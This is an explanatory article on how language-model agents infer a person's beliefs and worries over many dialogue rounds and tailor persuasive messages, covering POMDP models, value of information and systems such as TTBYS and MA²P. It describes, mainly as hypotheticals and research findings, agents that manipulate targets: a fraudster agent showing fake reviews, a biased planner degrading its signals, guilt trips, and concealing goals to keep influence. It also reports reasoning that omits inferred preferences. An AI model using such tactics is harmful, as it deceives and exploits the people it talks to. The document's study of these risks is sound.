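# How Language Model Agents Infer a Person's State and Act on It over Many Rounds of Dialogue

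## Agents, targets and the loop between them

A language model agent is a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots, together with whatever memory, extra modules or tools its builders have added, and it works towards a goal that someone has set. Some goals depend on a person. An agent that raises money for a charity succeeds only if somebody gives, and an agent that teaches fractions succeeds only if the pupil learns them. The person whose beliefs or actions the agent tries to change is the target. (Papers on persuasion often write "persuadee", and papers on chatbots usually write "user".)

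An agent of this sort can send the same good arguments to everybody. It can also try to infer, message by message, what a particular target knows, believes, wants or feels, and fit its next message to that. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point out that a back-and-forth exchange lets a system adjust its tactics to the person's input in real time, and that long conversations leave room for persuasion in steps too small to notice. It is hard to tell whether much of present-day agents' influence comes from such adjustment, because an argument that would persuade almost anyone will usually persuade the target too.

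### A donation in three rounds

Suppose a charity that digs wells runs an agent on its website to get a donation from each visitor. A visitor named Maya opens the chat. The agent knows almost nothing about her, so its *estimate*, meaning its current guess about her state of mind, is only that she is curious and undecided. It picks a *strategy*, the kind of move to make next, which in this case is to ask a question. In its *message*, the agent asks whether she ever gives to charity and whether anything puts her off. Maya's *reply* is that she gives sometimes but never knows where the money ends up. In the *revision*, the agent replaces "undecided" with the more exact guess that she is willing in principle and suspects charities of wasting money.

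The agent changes strategy based on the new estimate and supplies information. It writes that 84 cents of every dollar pays for wells and pumps, and that the audited accounts are one click away. Maya answers that this is better than she expected, but money is tight this month. The agent revises its estimate again, removing the worry about waste and adding her budget.

The agent's strategy is now to reassure Maya and ask for less. It writes that nobody should give money they need for rent, and that two dollars would help. Maya says she can manage two dollars. The agent revises its estimate to "willing" and stops asking.

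A round is one message from the agent and the target's reply; many papers call this a "turn". The target state is everything true of Maya now that is relevant to the gift, such as her suspicion of charities or her bank balance. The agent must infer that state from her words, some of which it drew out by asking (elicitation) and some of which she volunteered. The inference-and-action loop is the cycle of estimating the target's state, choosing and sending a message, and revising the estimate from the reply.

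Engineers who build autonomous machines have a more general version. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *MA²P*, define a closed loop as a process that perceives its surroundings, updates an internal state, selects an action, receives feedback and carries on. In their notation,

$$s_t = \mathrm{Enc}(x_{\le t}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t).$$

For the donation, $x_{\le t}$ is everything Maya has written so far, Enc boils it down to the estimate $s_t$, and $\pi$ is the rule that turns the estimate into the next message $a_t$. Pred forecasts how a message would change her state, which lets an agent compare several messages before it sends one. An agent could run the loop without Pred, though it would then be choosing messages by habit. (The estimate can also be a set of probabilities over possible states, which turns the loop into a decision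 problem with a hidden state.)

### Scripts, profiles and fluent replies

A fixed script has no loop, so it would have sent Maya the line about audited accounts even if she had said she trusted charities completely but hated giving her card details to websites.

Tailoring messages to a profile comes closer to this loop. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* defines personalized persuasion as fitting a message's content to someone's preferences, needs and motivations. A persuader can do this with data gathered long before any conversation. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to do so in 2016, with advertisements built around personality traits inferred from social media use and online quizzes. Such a profile can supply an agent's opening estimate, but it becomes part of a loop only if the person's replies can overturn it. *Mind Modeling (2026)* similarly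 contrasts a standard user profile, which tends to reduce a pattern of behaviour to one stable trait, with a model of the user's mind, which includes several possible explanations of the behaviour and is revised as evidence comes in.

A model that simply reacts well is the hardest case to distinguish from one that tracks a person's state. It answers Maya's worry about waste because that worry is the last thing in the conversation, but two rounds later it may ask for fifty dollars because it has kept no usable record that she is short of money. Zhang and colleagues describe a related failure in which the model identifies the obstacles but doesn't act on them. In their example, a persuader identifies "need money" and "busy schedule" as a person's reasons for avoiding psychotherapy, but still plans to stress the importance and benefits of psychotherapy. It never mentions insurance cover or flexible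 online appointments, which would have addressed the two obstacles.

### Reading minds, forwards and backwards

Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others, and to predict behaviour from them, theory of mind. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, somebody moves it to a box while she isn't looking, and the person taking the test has to say where she will look for it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, observe that a rule of thumb, that people look for things where they last saw them, gives the right answer without any thought about Sally's beliefs. They therefore separate associative theory of mind, which maps cues to likely behaviour, from causal theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of behaviour. An agent with the associative kind might have picked up that people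 who mention waste often give after they see accounts. An agent with the causal kind would represent Maya as someone who wants to help and whom one particular belief is holding back. Both would send her the same message in round two. (Using a causal model to plan how to change someone's mind is called planning theory of mind.)

A belief-desire-intention model is a more specific scheme that explains what people do by what they believe, want and plan. In this model, Maya believes that wells save lives, wants to help, plans to give, and then gives. A persuader sees only what she says at the end of that chain and has to work backwards. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this in a set order. From the dialogue so far, $h_t$, the system infers an intention $i_t = f(h_t)$, then a desire $d_t = f(i_t)$, then beliefs $b_t = f(i_t, d_t)$, with a different function $f$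 at each step, and it picks a strategy from all three. A mistake about intention therefore affects every later step. The paper scores desire as −1, 0 or 1, for a negative, hesitant or positive attitude to the request, and a worry counts until the conversation deals with it. Maya therefore scores 0 after her first reply (willing, but worried about waste), 0 after her second (the old worry has gone and a new one has arrived) and 1 after her third. "Desire" here means little more than attitude to the request, which is much narrower than what Maya wants.

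### Where the estimate sits

Ma and colleagues' system writes out its estimate in words before it replies. Zhang and colleagues divide the work among separate modules: Perception reads the dialogue for signs of belief and desire, World Model chooses a specific strategy, Persuader writes the message, and a short-term memory stores the history, the inferred states and the earlier strategies. (Despite its name, World Model outputs a strategy, whereas Pred in the general definition forecasts the target's state.) A plain chatbot has no such parts. Any estimate it has is in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

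Yida Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that simple classifiers could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares those figures with the 0.92 to 0.98 scored by a classifier that uses no pretrained model, only the frequencies of words and short strings of letters. The published accuracies therefore can't show whether the model has an internal representation of its user.

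Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) have better evidence in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, because they changed the model's activations as well as reading them. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then compressed the model's activations for that conversation into 128 numbers and injected these into a second copy of the model, which saw the questions but not the conversation. They trained only the compression and the injection, until the second copy's answers matched the first's. They could then edit the inferred user through these numbers, for example from male to female. In Llama-3.1-8B, such edits flipped 78% of the model's answers about the user, compared with 21% for edits to the raw activations and 13% for edits in a random direction. Edits could also change a film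 recommendation while the prompt stayed the same, so the prompt's wording cannot explain the change.

The edits also flipped answers about the other attributes 37% of the time. The experiments covered only three small models and 13 attributes fixed in advance, and did not test longer interactions. So there is fair evidence that a model can hold an implicit estimate and act on it, but much less evidence that it revises the estimate properly from round to round.

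Maya could not tell which of these designs she was talking to, because all of them could produce the sentence about audited accounts, and so could an agent that sends that sentence to everyone. Moore and colleagues point out that a model may succeed at open-ended persuasion with memorized arguments, familiar rhetoric or facts that are new to the target, so success doesn't show that it modelled anyone's mind. Even a written estimate is weaker evidence than it seems. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models (2026)* documents cases, in single-call tests, where a model adopted preferences it had inferred from a user's emails, messages, browsing or notes without recording this in its written reasoning.

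### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Maya's agent was honest with her, but nothing in the loop required it to be. El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person can, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is a type of manipulation that plants false beliefs, so the agent would have deceived Maya if it had invented the 84 cents. Coercion doesn't count as persuasion, because it relies on incentives that nobody could be expected to resist. An agent that threatened to publish Maya's browsing history unless she paid would be coercing her. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation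 are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite solid evidence on exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a tighter definition of manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers a decision by exploiting weak points in how the target decides, and the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. Rational persuasion and coercion are open by comparison, since people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them. Deception is again one form of manipulation, as when someone who wants the house cleaned lies that a mother is coming to visit. Susser and colleagues worry most about digital platforms that keep learning about people while people use them, much as an agent in a loop does.

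These accounts disagree about guilt trips. The agent might have answered Maya's remark about her budget by saying that she must have spent more than two dollars on coffee this week while children drank from ditches. Everything in that message could be true, and Maya would see its purpose at once. El-Sayed and colleagues list stirring up negative emotions among manipulative strategies. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert manipulation, and strictly they would say that the agent had not succeeded in manipulating her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulation. The objection looks right, at least for agents that talk, because a definition that requires secrecy would not count an agent as manipulative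 even if it openly nagged somebody for a week.

Intent is also a problem, because Susser and colleagues require it for manipulation and it isn't obvious that a language model has any. An agent rewarded for donations might come to use guilt trips simply because they bring in money. The Stanford entry describes several replies. One drops the intent requirement, and another holds that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. A third, from the philosopher Michael Klenk, treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator disregards whether their method shows the target any real reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by defining manipulative outputs in terms of their likely effects.

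According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A guilt trip that costs Maya two dollars would probably not qualify. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation is also harmful as a process, even when it fails, because it subverts a person's ability to deliberate. Rational persuasion can lead to harm too. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by good arguments to cook a child a nutritious meal, unaware that the child is allergic to an ingredient. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, denies that manipulation always undermines people's autonomy and argues that anyone who claims a technology has this effect needs to test for it.

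Sources also define persuasion and manipulation differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and describes manipulation as deceiving them, so a truthful guilt trip does not clearly fit either term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) ties manipulation to a lack of full awareness or understanding. Because the boundary is so hard to draw, the report also covers some influence that readers might think harmless. Broader definitions are more workable for describing what agents do. Persuasion then covers any change of belief or action short of coercion, and is rational when the target can inspect and reject the reasons. Manipulation deceives the target, or bypasses or exploits the target's reasoning, and is often, but not necessarily, covert.

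### A tutor, a fundraiser and a fraudster

Maya's remark that money is tight would be useful to other agents too. A tutor for a course on household budgeting would revise its estimate to "worried about this month's bills", put off the lesson on pensions and work through her rent and groceries with her. The fundraiser asks for two dollars. A fraudster's agent would reach the same estimate and offer her a loan with guaranteed approval and a fee payable today. If she asked whether the loan was safe, it would take the question as a sign of doubt and show her a fake positive customer review.

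The loop is the same each time, and a more accurate estimate of the person's state helps every agent. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation itself. Many people seek out persuasion, such as from weight-loss programmes, and an honest argument can focus on the reasons that matter to a particular person. But someone prone to anxiety is easier to frighten, and an agent that has noticed the anxiety can exploit it.

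## The loop as a decision problem with a hidden state

The charity's agent has to choose each message based on a guess about Maya's state of mind. The standard model for such choices in planning research is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). With some algebra, we can use it to work out exactly when an agent benefits from learning what a target is thinking.

### From a lost robot to a conversation

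*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the model with the example of a robot finding its way around an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots a turn or mistakes a corridor for a corner, so even with a map it can't be sure where it is.

The robot's location is the hidden state $s$. When the robot takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$, which is the transition function. The robot earns a reward $R(s,a)$ and receives an observation $o$, such as a glimpse of a junction, with probability $O(s',a,o)$. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, however the robot got there.) The robot's aim is to maximise the expected sum of its rewards,

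$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Since the robot can't see $s$, it keeps a belief $b$, which gives every possible state a probability $b(s)$. After each action and observation it works out a new belief $b'$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

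The sum estimates where the action has probably taken the robot. The factor $O$ gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the others all look alike. The robot starts with equal probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4. It tries to move east, which works nine times out of ten and otherwise sends it west, and it doesn't see the goal. From square 2 it would probably have reached the goal, so it probably didn't start there. Its belief becomes 0.10 for square 1 and 0.45 each for squares 2 and 4. After another move east without seeing the goal, the probability that it is in square 4 rises to 0.74. An agent can learn in the same way from what a person doesn't say. If Maya reads about the audited accounts and never mentions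 waste again, she has probably stopped worrying about it.

| Part of the model | The robot | The charity's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state $s$ | Its location | What Maya knows, wants and worries about |
| Action $a$ | Moving, reading a sign | A message, such as a question or a smaller request |
| Transition $T$ | The chance that a move works | The chance that the accounts remove her worry |
| Observation $o$ and its probability $O$ | What the sensors report | Her reply, and how likely someone in her state would be to write it |
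| Reward $R$ | Reaching the goal | A donation, perhaps minus a cost for each message |
| Belief $b$ | Probabilities over locations | The estimate, as probabilities over her possible states |

The belief has to include the agent's uncertainty as well as its best guess. A robot that is almost certain of its location should keep moving, but a lost one should stop and read a sign. If the agent computes its belief correctly, nothing else in the history would help it choose an action, so in principle it could discard the transcript.

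The model also treats actions that gather information and actions that get things done the same way, because nearly every action does both. The robot loses time when it stops to ask the way, and it learns that it has reached a dead end when it crashes into a wall. Similarly, the agent may remind Maya of a scandal when it asks what puts her off charities, and it learns something about her budget when she turns down a request.

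Engineers applied this framework to conversation well before language models existed. In telephone systems, the hidden state included what the caller had said. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, explains that speech recognisers make errors that a system can't reliably detect, so the system never knows the state of the conversation for certain. *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (2013) splits the state into the user's last utterance, the user's current intention and the context. The observation is the recogniser's list of what the user may have said. Typed text removes speech recognition errors, but the agent still has to work out what Maya means by "money is tight".

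The builder can choose any reward, and the general model does not require it to include the target's own interests. Zeng et al. (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, reward a persuader for agreement and donations and penalise it when the target changes their mind.

### What a question is worth

Suppose a shop runs an agent that sells electric bikes. Half of its targets hesitate because of the cost, and half because they doubt that the bikes are safe. The agent has time for one argument. An argument that matches the target's worry succeeds with probability 0.6 and a mismatched one with probability 0.1. A generic argument, such as that most owners would buy the same bike again, succeeds with probability 0.4 whatever the worry. (These numbers are purely illustrative.)

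If the agent picks a worry at random and argues about it, it succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.35$. The generic argument succeeds with probability 0.40, so without any inference the agent should send the generic argument to everybody.

Now let the agent first ask what is holding the target back. People don't always know or admit what worries them, so suppose that the answer is right 80% of the time. If the target says "cost", the probability that cost is the real worry rises from 0.50 to 0.80. The cost argument then succeeds with probability

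$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.50.$$

The result is the same if the target says "safety". Asking therefore raises the agent's chance of a sale from 0.40 to 0.50. Decision theorists call this gain of 0.10 the value of information.

The target's response to the argument is evidence too. Say the agent argues about cost and the target still refuses. A refusal has probability 0.4 if the worry is cost and 0.9 if it is safety, so Bayes' rule gives

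$$P(\text{cost}\mid\text{refusal}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.32}{0.50} = 0.64.$$

Cost is still the more likely worry, because even an argument that addresses the person's actual worry fails 40% of the time. An agent that dropped the subject of cost after one failed argument would be overreacting.

The value of the question depends heavily on how often the generic argument succeeds. If it succeeds with probability 0.55, an answer that is right 80% of the time is worthless, because the matching argument succeeds with probability only 0.50. If answers are right with probability $q$, the matching argument succeeds with probability $0.1 + 0.5q$, which exceeds 0.55 only when $q$ is above 0.9.

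| How often answers are right | Success of the matching argument | Gain from asking, generic argument at 0.40 | Gain from asking, generic argument at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Inferring a person's state helps only when it would change the best action. With the stronger generic argument, the agent learns just as much about the target from an 80% answer as before, but it should send the same message whatever the answer. Even perfect knowledge of the target's state would add only 0.05. If its generic arguments are strong enough, an agent could therefore be very good at reading people and owe almost none of its success to that skill. Whether generic arguments are that strong is an empirical question.

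Asking questions can also lower the chance of a sale. If one target in five closes the chat when the agent starts asking about their worries, the agent's chance of a sale falls to $0.8 \times 0.50 = 0.40$, the same as if it had not asked. Even if no one leaves, a target who wonders why the shop wants to know may trust the next argument less, and a drop of ten percentage points in that argument's chance of success would also cancel the gain from asking.

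### Greedy choices and planning ahead

A greedy agent sends whichever message is most likely to succeed right now. It would never ask a question, because asking doesn't by itself sell a bike. An agent that plans ahead also considers how each message affects later rounds.

Suppose the bike shop's agent has two messages and one argument of each kind, with the weaker generic argument, and that a failed argument doesn't weaken the next one. The greedy agent starts with the generic argument, which succeeds with probability 0.40. If it fails, the failure gives no information about the target's worry, so the next argument succeeds with probability 0.35. The agent's overall probability of success is $0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.35 = 0.61$.

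An agent that plans ahead opens with the cost argument, which looks worse, at 0.35. If the target refuses, however, the probability that the worry is safety rises from 0.50 to 0.69, and the safety argument then has a chance of about 0.45. Overall this agent succeeds with probability 0.64. It has used an argument as a question. Asking outright would take up one of its two messages and leave it with 0.50, so the question that was worth 0.10 before is now a mistake. (It becomes attractive again if people tend to walk away after one irrelevant argument.)

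A fixed script that sends everyone the cost argument, then sends the safety argument to everyone who refused, also achieves 0.64 without estimating anything, so we should not credit the result to inference.

### When the target's state changes

So far the target's worry has stayed the same throughout the conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes a user who reveals something new from one who revises something already said. Someone looking for a restaurant in New York may add that they are vegan, which changes only the model's estimate of the state. If they decide on Brooklyn instead, the state itself has changed and the model has to discard part of its estimate. Users may also switch to a related task, such as booking a table.

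Tack and colleagues took problems with known answers and turned them into conversations in which a scripted user revealed, revised and switched requests before arriving at the original problem. GPT 5.5 solved 99.0% of a set of maths problems when each came in a single message, but only 80.5% after six such changes. The scripted users cooperated and stated every change openly, which a real target of persuasion often won't do.

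In persuasion, the agent causes many of the changes itself, and the transition function can represent this. For example, the target who refused the cost argument has a 0.64 probability of being worried about cost. Suppose the argument did settle the cost question for half of the people with that worry, but they then started worrying about traffic. The probability that the worry is cost falls to 0.32, and the safety argument's chance of success rises to 0.44. An agent that ignored the shift would put that chance at only 0.28 and choose the generic argument, which has a chance of 0.40. Most studies of persuasion would miss this shift because, as *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) points out, they measure beliefs only before and after the dialogue.

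Under a fixed transition function, the target responds to each message with set probabilities. But people also form a view of whoever is trying to influence them. A shopper who has read "only two left" on ten websites ignores it on the eleventh, and a seller who expects this will try something else. Each side's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, which makes the problem a game.

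*LLM Semantic Signaling Game and Mechanism Design* (Zhu, 2026) models one such game. A sender decides how to steer a language model's wording, the model produces a message with some randomness, and a receiver evaluates it. Receivers differ in awareness, which determines the features of language they notice, so some consistently miss cues that others would catch. For an agent in a loop, a person's awareness would be one more hidden quantity to estimate, and a dishonest agent could use the estimate to avoid cues that the person would notice.

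### Steering a crowd without lying

*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner, which could be a language model, that influences a long line of people one at a time. In the main example, the planner recommends a restaurant. Neither the planner nor the customers know whether it is good, but they share a public belief $b$, the probability that it is. The planner sends each customer a private signal, "good" or "bad", which is correct with probability $q$, called its precision. The planner incurs a penalty for moving $q$ away from a baseline $p$. The customer combines the signal with the public belief and decides whether to go. Everyone further back in the line sees that decision and knows the signal's precision.

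If the public belief is 0.60 and the signal's precision is 0.70, a "bad" signal lowers the customer's own belief to 0.39, so she stays away, and the people behind her can work out which signal she received. If the precision is only 0.55, a "bad" signal lowers her belief only to 0.55, so she goes anyway. She would have gone whatever the signal, so the people behind her learn nothing about it from her choice. The public belief stays at 0.60, and the next customer is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade, or herding.

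An altruistic planner wants customers to choose correctly. Unless the cost is too high, it pays for perfect signals when the public is most uncertain and stops once the public belief is strong. If it plans ahead, it keeps paying at stronger beliefs than a greedy planner would, because a customer who acts on good information also informs the customers after her.

A biased planner, such as one taking a kickback from the restaurant, wants people to go there regardless of its quality. When the public belief is moderately favourable, it pays to make its signals less precise, until bad news can't change anyone's decision, as in the numerical example. When the belief is close to settling against the restaurant, the planner may pay for clearer signals as a last resort. Those signals will probably be unfavourable, but only a precise one could still persuade people to go.

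Arghal and colleagues also simulated car sales in which a language model, EXAONE Deep 32B, acted as the planner, wrote the messages and played the buyers. For most levels of public belief, the model's choice of precision was within 10% of the mathematically optimal one. When the car was bad, planners biased toward selling it reduced the buyers' welfare by 40 to 50% compared with leaving the signals alone, even though they couldn't falsify or cherry-pick signals, knew no more than the buyers and couldn't hide their choice of precision.

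No people took part, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much harm a real system would do. The simulated buyers overreacted to messages that contradicted their beliefs and underreacted to messages that agreed with them, and the policy that was optimal for ideal reasoners worked less well on them. The mechanism is still worth taking seriously because it needs no lies and little insight into individuals. The planner's strategy depends only on the public belief. Knowledge of particular people enters the model as part of the cost of changing the precision. For example, a campaign might learn that a voter follows short messages best and send her a long article to confuse her.

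### Influence that wears off

Each customer in *Steering the Herd* meets the planner only once and so can't learn how it behaves and resist it, but drivers who meet the same self-driving car repeatedly can. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) studied such repeated meetings with 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator. Each person met a simulated autonomous car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car's goal was to slow the human down without a collision. It treated every meeting as a new game in which it moved first and the human made the best response.

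This worked at first, but by the end the online participants chose to pass the car much more often, and the drivers in the simulator got significantly further along the road. The online roundabout was an exception, as people had rarely yielded there to begin with. The participants had learned what the car would do. General improvement at driving is unlikely to explain the change, because they had practised to expert level before the car appeared.

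Sagheb and colleagues' remedy is to model the adaptation. Their model has two hidden quantities: $z$, the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and $\phi$, the rules by which the person changes strategy in response to the robot. Writing $a^R$ for the robot's action and $a^H$ for the human's,

$$z_{t+1} = g_s(s_t, a^R_t, a^H_t, z_t, \phi_t), \qquad \phi_{t+1} = g_l(s_t, a^R_t, a^H_t, \phi_t).$$

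$s_t$ is the visible part of the situation, such as the positions of the cars, and $g_s$ and $g_l$ describe short-term and long-term change. Earlier methods either left out $\phi$ or held it constant. In a conversation, $z$ might be Maya's current willingness to give and $\phi$ how she reacts to guilt. She may become more willing after the first guilt trip but block the charity after the fifth.

The researchers tested a simplified version with a drone that repeatedly crossed paths with 11 people. The drone received a bonus for keeping people uncertain about its aims, so it switched at random between yielding early and yielding late. Over 25 crossings, it spent significantly less time backing away than a drone using the older method. In another study, 20 people drove alongside a car that used a near-exact solution of the full model. After 30 meetings in each setting, this car could still slow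 people down or cross ahead of them. People had learned to get round a car using the older method, even when the researchers added random noise to that car's movements. Participants found the full model's car harder to predict and said they changed their behaviour more because of it.

These are small laboratory studies of mostly young people, and yielding to a car is very different from changing one's mind. Influence may well fade faster in dialogue, because a target can close the chat window, whereas a driver who ignores a merging car risks a crash. The results suggest that an agent will overestimate its long-run influence if it assumes the way people respond never changes. They also suggest that an agent rewarded for lasting influence may gain by concealing its goal.

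### A floor plan that nobody has

Kaelbling and colleagues' method starts from a complete and correct model of the world, including a list of every possible state. A floor plan can provide that list for an office building, but nobody has a complete list of the reasons people don't buy electric bikes. Suppose a target's only problem is that he has nowhere to keep a bike, and the shop's agent lists only cost and safety. The agent has in effect given storage a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. Each refusal only moves probability between cost and safety, so the agent may become quite confident that he has a worry he doesn't have.

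In the example, the agent also knew the effect of every message. A real agent writes new sentences each time and has no record of how often they succeed with worried cyclists. It is equally unsure how reliable the answers are. If it assumes that answers are right 80% of the time when they are really no better than a coin toss, it will trust them and succeed with probability 0.35, compared with 0.40 if it never asked and sent everybody the generic argument. Even the reward can be hard to observe, since people sometimes say yes just to end a conversation.

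Exact calculation would be infeasible even with all these numbers. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) describes it as computationally intractable for spoken dialogue systems, which handled much narrower conversations. Builders therefore use approximations. The system in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) keeps a belief about the user and refines its model of how users respond as the conversation goes on. Zeng et al. let a persuader learn from trial and error, partly with simulated targets. Most language model agents don't maintain a separate belief. *PABU* (2026) notes that nobody knows the true dynamics or the ideal way to turn a history into a belief, so standard agents work from the entire transcript at every step, including the parts that no longer matter.

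## How working systems infer a target's state and choose a strategy

The simplest way to make an agent consider a target's state is to tell it to. Suppose Maya has written that money is tight this month. With a plain prompt, the model receives the charity's goal and the conversation so far, and writes the next message. With a reasoning prompt, it first writes a few sentences on what Maya probably believes and wants, then chooses a strategy, and then writes the message.

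Prompts that add planning or feedback have helped little, if at all, in tests. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared several such prompts with a plain one on GPT-3.5, with a second copy of the model playing the target. The agent had eight rounds to help a distressed person or to teach a pupil to translate a phrase into Italian. With the plain prompt, it succeeded in 76.9% of the emotional-support conversations. With the other prompts, it succeeded in between 75.4% and 80.8%, and in tutoring they all did worse than the plain prompt. Ma and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5, a much newer model. Asking it to reason step by step changed its accuracy at judging a target's attitude from 71.6% to 70.9%.

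### Working backward from an utterance

Ma and colleagues' system, TTBYS (*Think Thrice Before You Speak*), gives the model labelled examples as it works backward from intention to desire and belief. In one of their test cases, John has an interview for a job improving digital infrastructure in rural areas. His friend Mary urges him to study online privacy first. John thanks her but isn't sure how relevant privacy is, since he is focusing mostly on infrastructure.

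The system first summarises this exchange in a sentence or two, and the summary stands in for John's intention. It then looks up the five most similar moments in a store of 1,564 labelled ones. In John's case, four of the five carried the desire label −1, meaning unwilling. The system also reads off the probability that the language model itself gives to each attitude, and blends the two:

$$d^* = \arg\max_{d}\,\big[\alpha\,P_{\text{model}}(d) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{examples}}(d)\big].$$

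With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the model and the examples count equally. The examples gave −1 a weight of 0.8, and the system chose −1, the same label the annotators gave. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the unaided Qwen3-8B (the small open model that TTBYS ran on) all answered 0, meaning hesitant.

For the belief, the system looks up examples that fit both the summary and the inferred desire, and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes that John finds digital infrastructure interesting and doubts the benefit of studying privacy. For the strategy, the system blends the model's probabilities with ten examples, which now carry 70% of the weight. It chooses from nine strategies:

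| Strategy | What the persuader does | Share of labels in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of view | States an opinion, with or without reasons | 29.7% |
| Reflection of feelings | Puts the target's emotion into words | 16.7% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Acknowledges difficulties and encourages | 13.8% |
| Supplying information | Gives facts or advice | 12.1% |
| Logical appeal | Argues from causes and effects | 10.0% |
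| Giving examples | Describes a concrete case | 5.4% |
| Task inquiry | Asks an open question about concerns or motives | 4.8% |
| Personal story | Tells an anecdote | 3.9% |
| Enhancement of view | Repeats an earlier opinion more strongly | 3.7% |

Fewer than one label in twenty is a question, so a system that copies these persuaders will seldom ask its target anything.

The labels come from a dataset of 504 dialogues of about four rounds each, adapted from an existing benchmark, PersuasiveToM. Language models proposed the labels and people corrected them. Annotators first had to pass a test on 25 labelled examples, and 8 of the 23 candidates failed. The first 100 dialogues served as the test set, and the rest went into the store of examples.

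TTBYS scored 72.8% on desires, 1.20 percentage points above GPT-5 with a plain prompt (71.6%). On strategies, it led by 16.97 points (39.8% against 22.8%). The paper's abstract reports a lead of 22.80 points on beliefs, but the scores in its results table, 54.64% and 21.84%, differ by 32.80 points.

All of these scores measure agreement with annotators, not change in a person. The "correct" strategy is the one that the persuader in the dialogue used next, whether or not it worked. GPT-5 also had none of the labelled examples, because the method needs access to a model's internal probabilities. That matters in John's case, because somebody who didn't know the annotation rules could reasonably call him hesitant. Under those rules, a reply with only negative remarks about the proposal counts as −1, and a mixed reply counts as 0.

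Two other figures support the same conclusion. Qwen3-8B beat GPT-5 on beliefs by 17 points even without TTBYS, a gap that is hard to attribute to better insight into people. If the test dialogues have the same mix of strategies as the whole dataset, a program that always answered "expression of view" would also beat GPT-5, scoring about 30%.

The researchers also had six volunteers play targets, on topics the volunteers chose, while five linguistics graduate students compared the systems. The students judged TTBYS better than GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning at identifying the target's state in 45% of comparisons and worse in 29%. They judged it more persuasive in 43% and less persuasive in 36%. The researchers did not measure whether the volunteers changed their minds.

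### Separate modules for reading, planning and writing

MA²P, by Zhang and colleagues, is a system of separate modules. In one round, the target wants to save time and believes that online resources are good enough. The Perception module extracts this desire and belief from the conversation. The World Model module turns them into concrete strategies, which are to offer a trial that requires little commitment and to compare online with in-person help. The Persuader module then writes a message that proposes one short weekend session and asks the target to bring a writing sample, so that the target can compare live feedback with online feedback.

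Before the conversation starts, another module, Configurator, picks a general principle of influence, such as authority or social proof (people's tendency to do what others do). It picks the principle with the most recorded successes in the same domain, such as health or finance.

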